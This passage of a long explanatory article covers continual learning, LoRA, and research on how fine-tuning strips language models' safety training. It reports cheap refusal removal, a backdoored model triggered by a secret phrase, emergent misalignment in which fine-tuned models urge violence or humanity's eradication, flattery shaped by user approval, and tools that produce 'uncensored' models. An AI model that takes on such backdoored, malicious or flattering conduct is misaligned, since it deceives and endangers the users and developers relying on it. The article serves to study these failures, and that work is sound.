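Teaching the first fact well did not protect it from careless updates later. A company that wanted its model to retain something would have to be careful with everything it taught the model afterwards. The researchers caution that repeated statements also changed the weights more, so varied examples may help partly because they change the weights less.

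The old facts had not necessarily disappeared from the weights. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about an earlier fact, yet still assigned the original sentence a higher probability than it had before training. Typically, about 69% of the increase in log-probability remained. In these cases, 68.8% of the model's wrong answers contained material from a fact it had learned later. Learning the new facts seems to have caused the model to use them when answering questions about the old ones, although the researchers did not show that anyone could recover the old answers.

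Training the model on 20 facts also damaged unrelated abilities. The researchers tested it with 100 questions on mathematics, general knowledge and following a required format. Its average score fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after training on varied examples, the better of the two methods. That is a large drop for 20 facts, and a model that learned from the public would be given far more than that in a day.

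The researchers tried to reduce interference between the updates for different facts by keeping them mathematically separate. This raised the score on harder questions about earlier facts from 44.4% to 46.7%, too little to count as a clear improvement. When they put a fact back into the prompt, the model answered 77.4% of the harder questions about it correctly, even after all 20 updates.

The first version of *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* concluded that the prompt was the reliable place to put facts that had to last. The revised version drops this conclusion, which was rather broad for experiments on models with 4 and 8 billion weights. Most of the facts tested also contradicted what the models already knew, which may make them harder to add than ordinary news.

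Cursor can update Composer several times a day, probably because each update only has to make the model slightly better at programming, whereas the Qwen3 models had to absorb a series of unrelated facts. Cursor keeps training Composer on the same kind of work, with fresh data from the current version, and can discard a checkpoint that fails its tests.

A model can also be too rigid. In *Training Language Models That Can Continue to Learn*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) studied weight decay, a setting that pulls weights towards zero during training. They pretrained models with different amounts of weight decay, then fine-tuned them on tasks such as mathematics and medical questions. Models with more than the usual 0.1 often did better after fine-tuning, and the best model after pretraining was not always the best after fine-tuning. So a developer can prepare a model for later learning,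 at least to some extent. The researchers measured how well the models learned the next task, but not how much they would retain over a long series of updates.

### Research on models that keep learning

Several groups are trying to avoid the trade-off by storing new knowledge in a separate part of the model. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and Mirrokni, 2026) proposes a model that alternates between a wake phase and a sleep phase, which Search Engine Journal describes in *Google's Next Update Won't Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It*. In the wake phase, the model takes in new information and holds it in short-term components. In the sleep phase, it accepts no input while a training process transfers some of that information into previously unused weights, so that new facts need not overwrite old ones. The model then generates practice material and trains on the most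 useful part.

When the researchers taught a model to translate one unfamiliar language after another, it lost almost nothing of the earlier languages, whereas ordinary fine-tuning led to forgetting. This result is more encouraging than the one from the invented facts, but the experiments used Qwen models with only 1.7 and 8 billion weights, and the new facts came from documents instead of live users. Google has not announced plans to use the method in any product, and Search Engine Journal notes that no outside team has replicated the results.

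Another method, Synapse, comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology. According to Inc. Russia, it uses a second language model to turn new information into artificial news articles, questions, and examples of right and wrong answers, then trains the first model on them. On invented events set between 2030 and 2035, it raised the accuracy of Google's Gemma 3 to 79.07%, compared with 53.73% for an alternative method. Its success fits the finding that varied examples work better than repetition. The updated models were sometimes worse at exact figures, such as a hurricane's wind speed, which an ordinary database search handled better. The researchers have not yet tested Synapse with continuous updates from real news.

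Some experimental designs come closer to learning during use. An article in Communications of the ACM describes Titans, a design with extra layers whose weights continue to change while the model runs. These layers store what was surprising in the input and discard what no longer matters. The article raises the question of how this would work in products with many simultaneous users. If they all share one changing model, what one person types could affect the answers another receives. An operator could give each user a separate set of changing weights, but would then have a different version to test for each user.

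*Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs*, a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, tests whole systems with a new benchmark built from news events, changes to programming tools and users' personal histories. The benchmark measures whether a system can replace outdated information, combine new facts with old ones and recognize gaps in its knowledge. Methods that train the model and methods that look information up both showed systematic failures.

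### Has a frontier model crossed this line?

There is no public sign that any deployed model has its weights updated from use. Developers released several new models in October and November 2026. PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon* covers Gemini 4 Argon and Meta's Muse Wonder, and PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* adds Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon. In late November, Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #196* mentioned two more from OpenAI, Astra 6.2 and Sol 6.2. No developer is known to have described any of these models as changing its weights during use.

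This fits the assessment in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, that computer scientists have not yet made continual learning robust enough for today's large language models. But companies disclose too little about their updates for this to be proof. A developer would have good commercial reasons to advertise a model that learned from its users, but might mention a faster retraining schedule only in passing, if at all.

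The three claims inside "AI learns only in controlled training" therefore come out differently for a typical chatbot and for Cursor's products.

| Product | Do the weights stay fixed during use? | Does only the developer change them? | Does the developer test each change first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, between versions | Yes, partly using chats and feedback | Yes, but its tests missed GPT-4o's flattery |
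| Cursor's Composer | For about five hours at a time | Yes, guided by users' reactions | Yes; the only test Cursor names is CursorBench |
| Cursor's Tab | For about two hours at a time | Yes, guided by users' reactions | Cursor's account does not describe any tests |

The first claim is still literally true of Composer, because each checkpoint stays the same until the next one replaces it. But a customer may use two or three different models in a full working day, and a safety institute could not finish a careful review of one before Cursor replaced it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative contrasts today's sequence of training, freezing, testing and release with a future in which training and deployment merge. Cursor still follows every step of today's sequence, but much faster.

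The second claim holds for all three products if "change" means running the training. Users have no access to the weights, and the developer decides which of their reactions count and by how much. But users still influence what the model learns, and in GPT-4o's case their approval helped shape the model in a way OpenAI had not intended.

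## What does fine-tuning do to a model's safety training?

Many organisations fine-tune a model that somebody else developed, usually to make it better at a particular job. This often weakens the model's safety training, even if all the fine-tuning data is harmless. Someone who wants to remove most of a model's refusals may need only a few examples.

### Why fine-tuning is cheap

A neural network stores its weights in matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million weights, and a large model has many such matrices. Training all the weights takes far more memory than running the model, because the computer must also store a gradient for each weight and, usually, running averages of past gradients.

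Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, froze the original matrix W₀ and trained two much thinner ones, A and B. If x is the list of numbers coming into the layer, the layer now computes

output = W₀x + BAx

Suppose A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns. A reduces the 4,096 incoming numbers to 8, and B expands those 8 back to 4,096. The count of numbers passed from A to B, here 8, is the adapter's rank. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) gives an adapter's size as the rank times the total number of inputs and outputs. Here that is 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% of the 16.8 million in the full matrix.

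A tiny example shows what the adapter gives up in return. Take a matrix with 3 rows and 3 columns and an adapter of rank 1, in which B is the column (1, 2, 0) and A is the row (3, 0, 1). Their product is the change to the original weights:

```
3  0  1
6  0  2
0  0  0
```

Six trained numbers determine the change to all nine weights, but the rows can't change independently, because the change to each one is a multiple of A. A rank-8 adapter can combine eight such patterns. Hu's team, at Microsoft, suspected that adapting a model to a new task needs only a few patterns, and their results support this. In GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, a rank of one or two was enough for matrices 12,288 numbers wide, and LoRA generally did about as well as full fine-tuning on the tasks they tried.

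For GPT-3, the method cut the memory needed for training from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, and the file that stores the result from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Anyone who already has the original model can therefore get a customised version by downloading only that small file. The operator can keep the adapter separate or permanently add its weights, BA, to the original weights, W₀, in which case the customised model runs as fast as the original.

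With a closed model, the customer needs no special hardware at all, because the developer's fine-tuning service does the training.

### Ten examples for less than 20 cents

A company that fine-tunes a model to answer customers' questions may accidentally remove some of its safeguards, and someone else may try to remove them on purpose. Researchers call both tampering. The weights change in the same way in either case, but intent greatly affects what might prevent the damage, because a careful company will welcome a warning that a malicious user will ignore.

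In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) published the first widely cited measurements of both kinds. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, through OpenAI's service, and fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2 themselves. Before and after fine-tuning, they gave the models 330 harmful instructions covering 11 kinds of use that Meta and OpenAI prohibit. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of each response from 1 to 5. The harmfulness rate is the share of responses rated 5.

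| Training data | GPT-3.5 Turbo: rate before and after | Llama 2: rate before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ten harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (general instructions) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (tasks about images) | Not applicable | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates vary because each dataset came with its own system prompt, which the researchers also used in the test.

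Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. With fifty examples, Llama 2's rate rose to 80.3%. The training examples did not overlap with the test instructions, so the models had acquired a general tendency to comply and had not just memorised answers.

Screening customers' training data would have caught only some of these attempts. The team also wrote ten examples that contained nothing harmful but taught the model to put obedience first. Neither OpenAI's moderation tool nor GPT-4 flagged any of them, yet fine-tuning on them raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 0% to 87.3%.

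The results for Alpaca and Dolly are less dramatic but arguably more worrying, because these were ordinary collections of instructions and answers that many people used to make models more helpful. A business that fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on Alpaca would have had no reason to suspect that its model now gave the most harmful kind of answer to nearly a third of the test instructions. Safeguards against malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others, so a quick check of a few other subjects could have missed the damage.

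Even a broad test can miss deliberate damage. Qi and colleagues trained a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to misbehave only when a request contained a secret phrase. Its harmfulness rate was 63.3% with the phrase and 4.2% without it, not far above the original model's 1.8%.

Both models are now old. The team told OpenAI before publishing, and OpenAI may since have made its service harder to misuse in these ways. It could do so because the training ran on its own machines, whereas Meta has no such control over people's copies of Llama 2.

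### How newer open-weight models fare

Later studies of this kind of damage used different models, data and tests, so it was hard to tell whether one model was more fragile than another. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models in the same way. Sixteen were ordinary Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 0.6 to 8 billion weights. The remaining five were versions of Llama 3 that other teams had tried to make resistant to tampering.

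The trials covered nine kinds of tampering. Two fine-tune the model on harmless data, with or without an adapter, to imitate someone weakening its safety training by accident. Six use harmful data to change the weights. The last interferes with the model's internal activity while it runs, without changing the weights.

For each model and each kind of tampering, the team searched through 40 variants and recorded the most harmful result in which the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search could pick a model that agreed to every request but was no longer capable enough to give useful answers. When the search looked only for harmful answers, Qwen3-8B's MMLU-Pro score could fall from 59% to 18%.

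The team measured harm with StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests with an automatic grader. The grader scores each answer from 0 to 1, based on whether the model complies and how specific and convincing the answer is. For all 21 models, at least one kind of tampering led to a score above 0.74. Among the ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion weights, the worst-case scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.90.

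A model could score 0.74 by answering 74% of the requests perfectly and refusing the rest, or by answering every request with fairly specific and convincing advice, so the score is not the share of requests it complied with. The 0.74 is also a worst case, which shows what a persistent person could achieve rather than what usually happens after fine-tuning. On average, the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 chat model scored 0.85 after malicious tampering and 0.35 after fine-tuning on harmless data.

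The score also doesn't show that an answer would work. A convincing answer can be wrong, and a very small model may agree to explain something it knows little about. The limit on lost capability only ensures that the model knows roughly as much as it did before.

Because the scores depend on both willingness and ability, some comparisons between models are misleading. Llama models that Meta had trained to follow instructions usually scored higher after tampering than the corresponding base models. Hossain and colleagues looked at the answers and found that the two groups refused about equally often, but the instruction-trained models wrote better answers. In the Qwen3 family the order was reversed, apparently because the models with more training after pretraining both refused more and answered less well. Mistral's 7-billion-weight chat model already scored 0.64 before tampering, so it had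 much less safety training to lose.

Larger models did not resist harmful fine-tuning better than smaller ones. In preliminary tests with one kind of harmful fine-tuning, Qwen3-32B scored 0.86 and Qwen3-8B scored 0.81, while the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 scored 0.93 and the 8-billion-weight version scored 0.83. With a second kind, the two Qwen models scored about the same, at 0.88 and 0.89. Three comparisons are too few to conclude that larger models are more fragile, and their higher scores may partly reflect better writing. The results are still evidence against the hope that safeguards become stronger as models grow, but the largest model tested had 70 billion weights, and some open-weight models are many times that size.

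### Emergent misalignment

The experiments described so far tested whether a retrained model would comply with harmful requests. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that a model they had fine-tuned gave harmful answers to harmless questions. They had trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asked for help with Python code. In each example, the assistant supplied code with a security flaw that the user had not asked for and the answer did not mention.

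Besides writing bad code, the resulting model suggested violence as a way to make quick money, told users to electrocute themselves and advocated eradicating humanity, according to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026). Betley's team named the effect emergent misalignment. A misaligned model behaves contrary to its developer's intentions, and the misalignment is "emergent" because nothing in the training data resembled these answers.

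How often the model behaved like this depended on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the widely quoted rate of 20% comes from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards for their interesting answers. On 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance, the rate was 6%. The lower figure is the better estimate, but it is still high for a model fine-tuned only on code. Betley's team also fine-tuned GPT-4o on secure code, and that model did not become misaligned, so the cause seems to be the flaws in the code rather than fine-tuning on code in general.

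A model can become misaligned in this way and still refuse harmful requests. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced this misalignment in Qwen2.5-14B and tested the model with StrongREJECT, which TamperBench also uses. The test showed no strong sign of a problem, because the model's responses to openly harmful requests had barely changed. A company that checked only whether its fine-tuned model still refused such requests could easily judge it safe.

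Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and showed that the fine-tuning data need not be code. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight other fields, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance, and wrote three sets of answers: correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong. They then asked the fine-tuned models 44 unrelated questions and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malice or encouraged illegal or unethical acts, a stricter standard than Betley's.

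GPT-4o became misaligned after training on wrong answers in any of the fields tested, and stayed aligned after training on correct ones. When asked for ten ways to make money quickly, the version trained on bad car advice began its list with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than absurd ones, and they are also harder to find in a dataset.

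A dataset can cause misalignment even if only part of it is bad. Mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers in health advice data were wrong, and when three quarters of the examples in code data were insecure. But the wrong answers in these experiments came from a language model told to produce them. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned models on text that people had written naturally, they found broad misalignment only in models that had also become slightly incoherent or had been slightly misaligned to begin with. So bad data can cause emergent misalignment, but these results don't suggest that ordinary fine-tuning commonly does.

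### Why would bad code make a model malicious?

OpenAI's researchers offer an explanation that starts in pretraining, where a model learns how different characters talk, including cruel and dishonest ones, because it has to predict text by all sorts of people. When fine-tuning then rewards wrong answers, the model could learn each one separately, but strengthening a character who would give bad advice on anything has a similar effect on the loss and may be an easier change to make. That character also has views on money, power and human beings, so the model's answers on those subjects change too.

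To test this, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that broke GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million simpler patterns. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning and looked for patterns that had become more active. The most important one, which they called the "toxic persona", was normally active when the model read quotations from morally questionable characters. Several of the others were related to sarcasm.

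The team then changed the activity of these patterns directly. Strengthening the toxic persona pattern made the ordinary GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned versions behave better. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation. Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, provide further support. After training that rewarded wrong answers, OpenAI's o3-mini sometimes wrote in these steps that it was playing a different character, such as a "bad boy".

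Other groups have found signs that different kinds of bad data act on the same parts of a model. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked the attention heads in fine-tuned models by their importance to misaligned answers. Three of the five highest-ranking locations were the same in every model. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the original model's internal activity in response to a question helped predict how misaligned the answer would be after fine-tuning. Both findings fit the idea that fine-tuning strengthens something the model had already learned.

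The question is still open, and Domingues and colleagues list two rival accounts. In one, the model picks up on the intention or situation that the data implies. On this account, someone who hands over flawed code without saying so is probably deceiving the user, and the model generalises from that deception. In the other, the cause lies in the training process itself. The experiments supporting each account used different models and data, and no experiment has yet compared the two on equal terms. The accounts may also overlap, since a deceptive character is one way of representing a deceptive intention.

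### Which models are affected?

To test how general the effect is, Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o and 12 open-weight models, the largest with 671 billion weights. They gave the fine-tuned models 240 unfinished sentences to complete. One was about what the speaker would do to someone who had betrayed their trust. DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote that the speaker would end the friendship when it had been trained on secure code, and that the speaker would track the person down with a gun when it had been trained on insecure code.

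A model counted as affected only if the version trained on insecure code did significantly worse than the version trained on secure code. This comparison matters because any fine-tuning can make a model somewhat less safe, as the Alpaca results showed. GPT-4o was affected again. Only two open-weight models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, were affected in both training runs. Three others were affected in just one.

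Since the models in the two consistent cases were also very large, Schreiber and Goldstein concluded that larger models are more susceptible. The correlation between model size and the strength of the effect was 0.67, where 1 is a perfect correlation. When they fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, every one became more misaligned and the correlation rose to 0.90. However, both the reckless medical advice and many of the test sentences were about harming people, so part of that result may be the models repeating what they had learned.

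Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, discrimination and flattery, with about 3,200 test items. They left out items on the same subject as the training data, so that bad medical advice from a model trained on bad medical advice would not count. Nearly every dataset also had a harmless version with the same questions but good answers, and models trained on these versions hardly changed.

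The score is the increase in bad behaviour as a share of the largest increase possible. If a model deceives in 20% of its answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the score is (0.6 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 0.5. The table gives each model's average over all the behaviours and datasets. The number before the B in a model's name is its size in billions of weights.

| Model | Average increase |
|---|---|
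| Ministral-3-14B | 0.565 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.306 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.220 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.197 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.001 |

The two newest models, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, changed least. For Qwen3.8, the researchers suggest that the fine-tuning may have had less effect because the model's unusual design meant their adapters changed the attention weights in only 16 of its 64 layers. Its result may therefore not mean that developers have solved the problem. Ministral, at the other end of the range, lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. The team also trained each combination only once, and a second run can turn out differently, as Schreiber and Goldstein found.

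The two studies disagree less than they seem to. The link with size in the insecure-code experiment comes mainly from models with more than 200 billion weights, and the largest model in the table has 70 billion. The datasets also differ, and models of this size seem to react much more to bad advice than to bad code. When Domingues and colleagues put Betley's eight questions to the models they had trained on insecure code, the average rate of misaligned answers was zero.

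That zero also shows how much a result depends on the test. The eight questions did not reveal that the same models had become more discriminatory. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one of the eight behaviours. The largest differences were most often in deception, which a company would particularly want to know about.

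Ordinary data can dilute the effect of bad training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tuned two models, with 8 and 9 billion weights, on three kinds of bad advice mixed with normal conversations. Only one of the six fine-tuned models showed significant emergent misalignment, at 18%. Most companies that fine-tune a model on a large, mostly sound dataset are probably in a similar position.

### Can more training undo it?

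The first results suggested that further fine-tuning could reverse misalignment. Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on insecure code and fine-tuned it on secure code. Between 120 and 200 examples (the paper gives both figures) reduced the rate of misaligned answers to about 0.1% or less. Correct health advice, though unrelated to the insecure code, worked almost as well, reducing the rate to 0.5%.

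But in a broader test, some kinds of bad behaviour improved without fully returning to their original level. The model retrained on health advice was also more likely to keep writing insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. The researchers suggest that good data from another field may mainly suppress the wider misbehaviour, leaving more of the original bad habit in place.

Rao and colleagues found a more basic problem with evidence of this kind, which is that differences in answer length can distort the results. They trained Qwen2.5-14B alternately on risky and safe financial advice to see how easily it would switch. Initially, 40 safe examples restored good behaviour, and the model stayed well behaved even when they went back to the risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once they made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared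 and a second round of risky advice could misalign the model again.

This finding means that a quick recovery may depend on superficial features of the new examples, so it isn't safe to assume that a few hundred good answers will repair any damaged model. The finding doesn't refute the OpenAI result, which concerns a different model and different data.

Some repairs also suppress the misbehaviour without removing it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites work in which three common remedies reduced misaligned answers overall, but the answers reappeared with particular prompts, some of them entirely harmless. A developer who tested the repaired model without those prompts would think the repair had worked.

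Broad misalignment may be easier to avoid than to reverse. Schreiber and Goldstein saved checkpoints during training and found that most models learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task after a fifth of the training and showed no significant misalignment yet. In five of the seven runs with misalignment, stopping early would have avoided it while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned. Stopping early didn't work for models trained on reckless medical advice, which became misaligned much sooner. It also helps only people who want to keep the model safe and who test for misalignment during training.

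### Why safety training is so easy to undo

A language model has no separate set of weights that holds its safeguards, as the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative pointed out. When fine-tuning adjusts the weights to improve a customer-service bot, the loss measures only how well the model predicts the new answers. It doesn't penalise changes that also make refusals less likely, just as nothing protected the walking model's estimate for the walker while it learned about the runner.

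Qi and colleagues suggest two ways in which harmless data could do this. One is the catastrophic forgetting described earlier, with the model forgetting how to refuse. The other is a conflict between goals. A dataset like Alpaca consists of requests and an assistant fulfilling them, so it trains the model to be more compliant in general, while safety training teaches it to refuse a small number of requests.

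Neither suggestion fully explains why ten examples can outweigh the thousands or even millions used in safety training. Qi's team inferred that safety training makes only "relatively surface-level changes" to a model. Some of the same researchers later concluded, in work that Rao and colleagues summarise, that safety training mainly affects the first few tokens of an answer.

The first tokens matter so much because the model bases the rest of its answer on them. An answer that begins with an apology will most likely continue as a refusal, and one that begins as if to help will most likely go on to help. Safety training can therefore produce a very high refusal rate on harmful requests by changing little more than how the answers begin.

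Suppose a hypothetical model starts 99% of its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, and gives harmful help in 90% of the rest. Its overall rate of harmful answers is 0.01 × 0.9 = 0.9%. Now suppose fine-tuning reduces the share of answers that start with a refusal to 40% and changes nothing else. The rate becomes 0.6 × 0.9 = 54%. The model already had the harmful knowledge, and safety training had only made it unlikely to start using it, so it didn't have to learn anything new about the harmful subjects.

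This account explains why so few examples are needed, why the effect of ten examples spreads to hundreds of unrelated requests, and why tampered models in TamperBench kept nearly all their abilities. It also suggests that removing the knowledge itself, which Hossain's team did not test, might protect a model better than training it to refuse.

The loss of a thin layer of safety training does not explain emergent misalignment nearly as well. If that were the cause, fine-tuning should not produce emergent misalignment in a model that never had that layer. Wang and colleagues tested this on a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it gave misaligned answers to 7% of the test questions, in a few narrow areas, but showed no general malice. Fine-tuning on wrong answers made it about as broadly misaligned as it made the version with safety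 training.

Schreiber and Goldstein report a result that points the other way. In their experiments, the models that started out best aligned tended to deteriorate most, as one would expect if fine-tuning were eroding something that safety training had built. They concede that such models may just be more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind. At present, the loss of refusals looks like damage to a shallow habit, whereas emergent misalignment looks more like the strengthening of a character the model learned in pretraining. If so, a method that protects refusals might not prevent a model from turning malicious.

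## Who retrains released models, and what harm has come of it?

Some organisations fine-tune a released model for a particular job, and a growing number of people retrain one so that it stops refusing requests. What the original developer can do about either group depends on how that group gets access to the weights.

### Three routes to a retrained model

Someone who wants to retrain another company's model can download the weights if the company has published them, pay for the company's fine-tuning service, or steal the weights.

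| Route | Who holds the retrained weights? | Developer's control before retraining | Developer's control afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloaded weights | Whoever retrained the model | Can test the model, set terms of use or decide not to publish | Can take known offenders to court, but can't see or withdraw copies |
| Fine-tuning service | The developer | Can turn customers away and screen their data | Can test the new version, monitor its use and shut it down |
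| Stolen weights | The thief | Can guard the weights | Can pursue the thief, but can't see or withdraw copies |

Terms of use give developers little control. Meta's policy for Llama 3.1 prohibits harmful and illegal uses, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*, but Meta cannot know what people do with copies on their own computers.

With a fine-tuning service, the customer never receives the model's weights. Screening the training data can fail, as Qi's team showed, but the developer runs every copy of the customised model, so it can switch the model off once it discovers the problem.

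Someone who steals a model's weights can retrain them as freely as someone who downloads open weights. The consequences could be worse, because the developer of a closed model may rely partly on filters and monitoring outside the model, which a stolen copy would lack. There is little public evidence that anyone has retrained a stolen frontier model. The best-known case of a developer losing control of its weights happened in 2023, when someone posted those of Meta's first Llama model online after Meta had offered them only to approved researchers.

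Outsiders can also copy some of a closed model's ability without access to its weights, by training a different model on its answers. This is called distillation. According to the marketing news site PPC Land, Anthropic bans accounts that do this on an industrial scale but concedes that it often identifies them only after much of the copying is done. Whoever makes the copy decides what safety training it gets.

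### Who does it, and why?

Businesses retrain models to suit their own data and products, and a few also try to remove refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, mention a version of DeepSeek's R1 that the AI search company Perplexity retrained and published as "uncensored". Perplexity mainly wanted to remove Chinese political censorship, so the label "uncensored" is weak evidence of what a model's maker wanted it for.

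Researchers retrain models to study them, as in most of the experiments described so far. Some people working in security also have reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse requests. In *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, a report by the American broadcaster NPR on WXXI News, a terrorism researcher suggests that police could use such a model to simulate attacks. The head of Alice, an AI security company, gives cybersecurity research and catching criminals as other uses.

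Hobbyists have become much more important because a popular free program now automates the removal of a model's refusals, which no longer takes expertise. The program's developer told NPR that a very small number of companies currently decide what is acceptable, and that keeping unrestricted models for the powerful would "lock in" their power. He sees an AI model as a tool, like a search engine, that criminals will inevitably use along with everyone else.

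Criminals and extremists can use the same program or download a model that a hobbyist has already altered, so the hobbyist's intentions are a poor guide to how the model will be used.

States depend least on models released by others. In *Our position on open-weights models*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the most dangerous model may be one that a government trains in secret for its army and security services. If he is right, restricting open-weight models would do little about the most capable states, although a poorer government might still benefit from a model it could not have built.

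### How many altered models are there?

Nobody knows how many retrained models exist, since people can keep them on their own computers. The available counts cover only shared models with weakened refusals.

NPR found over 6,000 models with refusals removed on Hugging Face, the largest public website for sharing models, compared with about 600 in 2024. This count covers only models altered by one recently developed method, which edits the weights without ordinary fine-tuning. Some of the increase may come from people who would previously have used a different method, so the number of people removing refusals may not have grown tenfold.

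*AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, a Financial Times report republished by The Irish Times, describes a program that automates this work. The program's developer said that people had used it to create more than 3,500 altered models since its release in 2025, and that those models had been downloaded 13 million times. Both figures are his own, and he has an obvious interest in large ones. The downloads could also represent far fewer than 13 million users, because one person can download a dozen versions and automated systems may fetch the same file repeatedly.

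CBS News reports a higher count from Tech Against Terrorism, a British non-profit, which found more than 29,000 repositories on Hugging Face in late September 2026 that advertised models as uncensored or without safeguards. A repository is a folder of files, and several may hold the same altered model in different formats. The label also doesn't prove that the alteration worked.

The three counts overlap, so they can't be added together, but they leave little doubt that altered models are common and easy to find. Tech Against Terrorism says that altered versions of popular open-weight models appear online less than three days after release, and the program's developer claims to have removed the safeguards from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes. If a government institute takes weeks to examine a new open-weight model, many people will already be using versions it has not examined by the time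 it publishes its findings.

### What harm is documented?

The clearest harm is imagery of child sexual abuse. In the first half of 2026, the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, found 6,310 AI-generated still images that met the legal definition, compared with just over 4,500 in all of 2025, according to the Free Press Journal's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (2026). Some of the images showed children under two. *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse material reached record high in 2025* (Henrys, 2026) gives a higher total for 2025 of 8,029, which includes videos.

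Real children are among the victims, as offenders use photographs of children they know. A British service that helps children block intimate images of themselves had already received 420 reports of suspected fakes in 2026, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

Trained analysts assessed each image, so the evidence that this material exists and is increasing is strong. The evidence about how people made it is much weaker, because none of these figures separates images made with retrained models from those made with unaltered models or ordinary apps. Henrys quotes an offender who was surprised at "how uncensored" the technology was, which could describe any of these tools. Britain has made it a crime to adapt an AI model to produce such material, so its government evidently considers retraining part of the problem. But nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much of the material comes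 from retrained models.

The public record on terrorism consists mostly of claims. Agenda Digitale's *The risks of "uncensored" AI in the hands of terrorists* (2026) describes a chat group of Islamic State supporters in which a user allegedly asked an "uncensored AI" about explosives. WXXI News adds that the user named a target in the United States. Neither account identifies the model or reports an actual plot. Tech Against Terrorism knows of one chatbot that extremists have built, but otherwise found no evidence that terrorists or extremist groups use the models it tested.

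The evidence on ordinary crime is no better. Alice found one user of a cybercrime forum who wanted a model's help with scam calls and another who recommended the program for removing refusals. This shows interest, but not that anyone made the calls or lost money. There are also reports of chat services for criminals, and Wallace and colleagues cite a 2023 paper on two of them when they warn that attackers may fine-tune open-weight models. But such a service could also run on a closed model with a cleverly worded prompt, and its customers couldn't easily tell which kind they were using.

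Closed models have caused harm too. NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots to plan mass violence and to make fake sexual images of children, despite the safeguards. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* mentions a case, revealed in September 2026, in which someone used Claude in ways that could support work on biological weapons. The developer of a closed model can at least search its records for such cases, but the developer of an open-weight model gets no records when someone runs it offline on a laptop.

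Because of this difference, the lack of confirmed attacks is only weak evidence that altered models are safe. It is still some evidence, because if altered models readily turned people with bad intentions into capable attackers, some cases would probably have become known through arrests and court proceedings, which don't depend on the developer's records. But the models of 2024 and 2025 may not have been good enough to make much difference to someone planning an attack, in which case the lack of attacks would be less reassuring about later models.

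### What have tests of altered models found?

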